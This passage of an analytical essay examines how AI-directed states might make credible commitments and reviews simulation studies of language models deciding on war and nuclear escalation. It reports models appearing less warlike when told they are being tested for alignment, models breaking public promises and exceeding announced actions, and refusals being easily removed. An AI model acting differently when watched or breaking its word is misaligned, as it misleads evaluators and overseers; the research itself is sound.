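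Perfect reassurance may be unnecessary, because rivals will be uncertain whether AI can provide overwhelming power. Suppose a preventive war would do a rival 20 units of harm and domination would do it 100. The rival would attack only if it thought domination was more than 20% likely. If it was sure that the United States would gain the power to dominate it, it could tolerate up to a 20% chance that the United States would use that power. If it thought the United States had only a 40% chance of gaining that power, it could tolerate up to a 50% chance of the United States then using it.

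### Building restraint into AI systems

Restraint could also be built into the AI itself. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI systems to behave. This would give rivals some evidence of American intentions, even if officials could get round it. The commitment would be much stronger if every American system reliably refused to help attack another country's independence.

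Developers cannot yet guarantee that an AI system will refuse to design weapons. Training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour, users find ways round refusals, and anyone with a copy of the model can often remove its restrictions cheaply. Rivals would also have to check that the United States had no secret systems without these restrictions. Even a system that refused to design weapons might do research that other people could use to make them, or help build a successor that would not refuse.

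Engineers could instead build limits into the weapons. A missile might disable itself if it entered a rival's airspace, or a defensive system might fire only after detecting an attack. Patell and Guest think the first kind of limit would be easier to enforce, because a weapon's location is easier to determine than who attacked first. They also consider a mechanism that would cut the power to important military data centres if their own country struck first. Rivals would have to be able to inspect all these devices, and the limits would make little difference if the state had enough other weapons without them.

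In an AI-directed state, a specification would cover the systems making the decisions as well as the tools they used. A president can replace an AI adviser that refuses to plan an invasion, but an AI government trained to reject invasion might never choose to invade. That training would make a promise not to invade more believable only if nobody could retrain the system. Otherwise, one software update could change the state's aims, and rivals would have to check them again after every update.

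### Programs that can read each other

If rivals could read an AI system's code and work out what it would do, they would not need to rely on its promises. Game theorists study this possibility as "program equilibrium", a term Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. In their models, each player chooses a program to act on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before acting.

Suppose two states each decide whether to cooperate or to exploit the other. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both try to exploit. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each state does better by exploiting, no matter what the other does, so ordinary players who meet only once both end up with 1.

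Suppose each state submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and exploits it otherwise. The two programs match, so they cooperate and each state gets 3. If either state submitted a different program to try to get 5, the other state's program would exploit it, and the state that switched would get at most 1. Neither state can gain by changing its program, and neither needs a domestic public or a world government to enforce the deal.

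Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are fragile, because a harmless difference in the code would prevent cooperation. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code differs.

Readable code does not guarantee a fair deal. Suppose one state's program will cooperate 60% of the time and exploit the other state 40% of the time, but only if the other state always cooperates. The first state would average 3.8 and the second 1.8, but the second would still accept because it would get only 1 by refusing. A state that could commit itself first might therefore use transparency to extract concessions.

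Real governments would struggle to meet the theory's conditions. Modern AI systems consist of billions of numbers, and a rival with a copy could not prove how the system would behave in a crisis. The rival would also need proof that the copy matched the system in charge. A state would be reluctant to provide a copy anyway, since the rival could search it for weaknesses or use it to learn the worst terms the state would accept. CSET notes a similar conflict between transparency and security in its work on AI signals.

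### Comparing the substitutes

The table compares these substitutes with an accountable public. Its judgements are deductions from the arguments above, on the assumption that nobody inside an AI-directed state could enforce its commitments.

| What supports the commitment | Can a rival see it? | Could the state secretly change it? | Does it bind when breaking it pays most? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accountable public | Largely, through elections and the press | With difficulty | Only if voters object to the breach |
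| Automatic retaliation | Only with good intelligence or a demonstration | Yes, by adding an override | Yes, if there is no override |
| A rule for signalling | A law is visible, but an algorithm may not be | Yes, especially an algorithm | Probably not without outside enforcement |
| Autonomous weapons on a border | Usually | Their orders, yes | No, because withdrawing them is cheap |
| Chips held abroad | Yes | No, while the host controls them | Only if they are worth more than the gain |
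| Model specifications | The text is visible, but behaviour is hard to check | Yes, by retraining | Only if the training holds |
| Weapons with built-in limits | Only with inspections | Yes, without continued inspections | Yes, if there are no other suitable weapons |
| Programs that read each other | Yes, if the state shares the real code | Yes, by running different code | Yes, if that code stays in control |

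Chips held abroad are the hardest of these for a state to tamper with, because somebody else controls them. Inspectors whom the state doesn't control could likewise make several of the others more dependable. An AI-directed state could therefore gain credibility by giving foreigners some of the power to punish it that its own public had lost. It would have to do this early, while the foreigners were still strong enough to use that power. A state that expected to dominate them soon would have the least reason to give it to them.

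## How language models behave in simulated crises

An AI-directed state would need outside enforcers less if its AI systems already behaved as though a public could punish them. They might, because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned from human writing, much of it about leaders who had to worry about voters. Researchers have put these models in a leader's place to see how they make decisions about war, but only in simulations.

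Early studies mainly examined whether models escalate. A brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a 2024 wargame in which every model tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained with human feedback. Later studies have looked more closely at which facts make a model more likely to choose war.

### Public support and the chance of victory

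Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to play the leader of a nuclear-armed country and decide whether to order a military intervention. Some of the five scenarios resembled the invasions of Iraq and Ukraine and a possible invasion of Taiwan. Chupilkin varied seven facts in each scenario, which gave 640 versions, and ran each version 100 times. The model answered on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely invade), and its average answer was 35.

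| Change in the scenario | Effect on the answer, in points |
|---|---|
| Domestic support of 65% rather than 25% | +25.6 |
| Chance of quick victory at least 70% rather than at most 30% | +22.9 |
| Universal rather than limited international condemnation | −8.9 |
| At least 10,000 of the country's own soldiers killed rather than at most 1,000 | −7.6 |
| Severe rather than modest economic damage | −6.5 |
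| At least 10,000 foreign civilians killed rather than at most 5,000 | −5.7 |

The seventh fact, whether the opportunity to attack was about to close, made little difference. The sizes of these effects depend partly on the figures Chupilkin chose. A larger gap between the two civilian death tolls might have had a larger effect, so the results don't show that opinion polls generally influence the model more than deaths do.

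These results also don't show that the model was responding to audience costs. Nobody in these scenarios had made a threat, so the public couldn't punish a leader for backing down from one. The prompts didn't specify whether the public could remove the leader, and a model might consider public support simply because an unpopular war is hard to sustain. In the scenario resembling Taiwan, a "Central Military Commission" presents the invasion plan, as it might in China. Domestic support still added 23 points there, compared with 24 in the scenario resembling Iraq. The model may therefore have been responding to public approval whether or not the public had any power, though the two scenarios differ in other ways.

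Chupilkin tried the scenario resembling Ukraine on four other models. All of them chose to invade more often when domestic support was high, but the effect ranged from 1 point for GPT-4o, which almost never chose to invade, to 19 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Oddly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to invade less often when victory was more likely.

A follow-up, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), covered 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The chance of success now mattered most, followed by civilian deaths and then domestic support. Domestic support had about half the effect of success and was not the most important fact for any model. Newer models may give public opinion less weight, but the prompt had also changed. It described each fact only as "high" or "low", and the war's aim was to force another government to change its policy.

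Chupilkin then added one sentence to the prompt: "You are tested for alignment with human values". Average willingness to start the war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. Even after allowing for the narrower range of answers, the effect of domestic support halved and the effect of success shrank by almost a third. The effect of civilian deaths hardly changed.

If models behave this way whenever they recognise a test, evaluations will make them look more peaceful and less responsive to public opinion than they are. But the added sentence also mentions human values, so it may have worked partly as a hint about the kind of answer the researcher wanted.

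### Advice to different countries

The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, tested whether models give different countries different advice. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios and varied the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions. Of the seven models they tested, Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B were the most likely to recommend force, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the least likely.

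When the only options were to use force or not, three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half of the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. In a later version of the benchmark, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues added the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. According to CSIS's summary of the results, *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, all eight models recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia.

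Jensen and colleagues suggest that a country's type of government may influence the advice models give it. But India, also a democracy, received less aggressive advice than the United States and Britain, which counts against that idea. The models may instead have learned from historical writing that Washington and London often intervene abroad.

One scenario does include a Level II constraint, with unions pressing a government to reject a trade deal. But the unions object in every version, so the benchmark can't show how much their objection matters.

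### The King's College London crisis games

Testing whether a model keeps its word takes more than a single question. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play out nuclear crises against one another in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, the two models in a game assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities.

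Payne counted how often a model's action roughly matched its announcement.

| Model | Matched | Went further than announced | Fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, but it went further than announced in 60% to 70% of its more serious actions. A public that punished leaders only for backing down would not have prevented this.

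These figures provide little evidence about whether threats work. Each model saw its rival's announcement only after both had acted, so an announcement couldn't deter the rival's move on the same turn. The models also made 285 conditional threats about later actions, and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The rules discouraged concessions because the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and territory decided the winner. Several scenarios also included a warning that the country would lose its allies or face new challenges if it backed down.

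The games included some domestic politics. One side's leader was an elected president worried about looking weak, and the other's was a party leader who had staked his prestige on challenging the established order. But no voter or committee could act against either leader, and the two sides had different armies and nuclear arsenals, so comparing them can't show the effect of elections. In one game Claude described GPT-5.2's leadership as "trapped by domestic constraints" and concluded that it lacked resolve. Khrushchev and Nasser also saw a rival's public as a source of weakness.

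### What the 95% figure counts

News coverage focused on the claim that the models used nuclear weapons 95% of the time. Payne reports that percentage for two different findings. In 95% of games, both sides made at least a nuclear signal, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes rather than all-out nuclear war, also occurred in 95% of games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the first finding in its headline and quotes Payne on the second.

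Both figures can be correct, because 20 of 21 games is 95%. But they count games with at least one nuclear use, not the share of decisions that led to one. The average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides had about 32 opportunities between them to use a nuclear weapon. If the probability had been only 5% each time, about 81% of games would still have included at least one use.

The figure for tactical nuclear use may also be too high. Payne counted every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two threats to attack the rival's homeland ranked above it. A model that only made one of these threats could therefore be counted as having used tactical nuclear weapons.

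To represent accidents, the simulation also made some nuclear-level actions more extreme at random. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 of these accidents and objects that the totals for the models' behaviour include them. Payne does acknowledge that accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars; Gemini chose the third deliberately.

The defence analyst P. W. Singer thinks such studies address the wrong question. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that no political leader would hand a nuclear decision to a machine. He says democratic leaders who proposed it would face a public outcry and lose their jobs, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. He worries more that AI will speed up arms races, mislead leaders and leave them less time to think.

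His argument is persuasive about today's governments, and Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. But the argument depends partly on voters being able to end a leader's career. In an AI-directed state, voters would already have lost that power, so only rulers' pride would stand in the way of letting models make those decisions. The games are still weak evidence of how such a state would behave, because developers would probably train its systems for the job.

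### How much depends on the set-up

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six out of eight when there was one. It reached the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change. Even so, a researcher who had run only one kind of game would have badly misjudged the model.

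In an earlier study by Payne, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models could negotiate, match a rival's move or escalate, and they escalated once in more than 700 decisions. The language of the prompt may also affect how models behave. Payne's crisis games were all in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether the cultural associations of Japanese make models more restrained.

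Communication also changes the results, even when models can promise peace and then attack. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), Chupilkin had pairs of models repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing. The best outcome for each model was to attack while the other did nothing, but peace was better for both than attacking each other. War broke out in 65% of games without communication and in 42.5% of games where the models could send each other public messages. When the models knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war.

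*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models readily break public promises when it serves their interests. AI-directed states may therefore be unable to reassure each other just by talking.

The models in these studies have nothing at stake, since they have no office to lose or city to protect. When a model takes account of voters or insists on its credibility, it may be continuing a familiar kind of story about leaders rather than responding to the incentives in the simulation.

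### An experiment that would test accountability

No published simulation seems to have varied whether anyone can remove the leader. Chupilkin lists domestic audience costs as one subject that games between models could explore, and Jensen and colleagues suggest directly testing the effect of government type.

Researchers could adapt the survey experiments on empty threats. A model would lead a country whose rival is about to seize an island. In half the runs, it would already have threatened force. The rival would then go ahead, and the model would have to fight or back down. Every prompt would say that 60% of the public would disapprove of a retreat, but some would say that voters could remove the leader in three months, while others would say that nobody could. Because disapproval would stay the same, the experiment would separate its effect from that of the power to punish, which *The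 Prompt War* did not do.

Suppose that a model facing an election fights in 50% of runs after making a threat and 30% without making one. If nobody can remove it from office, the figures are 42% and 30%. A threat then adds 20 points with an election and 12 without, so 8 points come from accountability. The other 12 would have to come from something else, such as a tendency to act consistently that the model learned in training. Measuring the 8-point difference to within about 4 points would take roughly 2,200 runs of each of the four versions of the scenario. Researchers should spread the runs over many wordings, or they would learn only about one prompt.

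Other versions could test more of the theory. A second model could play the rival and be told in its prompt whether the leader faces an election. If it gave way more often to threats from leaders facing election, that would support Fearon's conjecture about democracies. Another version could simulate a negotiation in which only some leaders need a parliament's approval, to test whether those leaders hold out for better terms.

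Researchers could also reverse the incentive by inventing a public that removes leaders who fight and rewards those who retreat. A model that responds to accountability should then back down more often. If a model kept fighting to honour its threats, it would probably be repeating claims about leaders and credibility from its training data.

Other models could play the voters and end the leader's time in office, which would make the punishment real within the game. But models might not respond to punishment as people do. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested 11 models in a game where players decide how much to pay into a shared fund and can spend money to punish one another. People usually contribute more when others can punish them, but the models that spent the most on punishment had the largest falls in contributions.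 Researchers would therefore need to run the same crisis game with human players to see whether models respond to accountability as people do.
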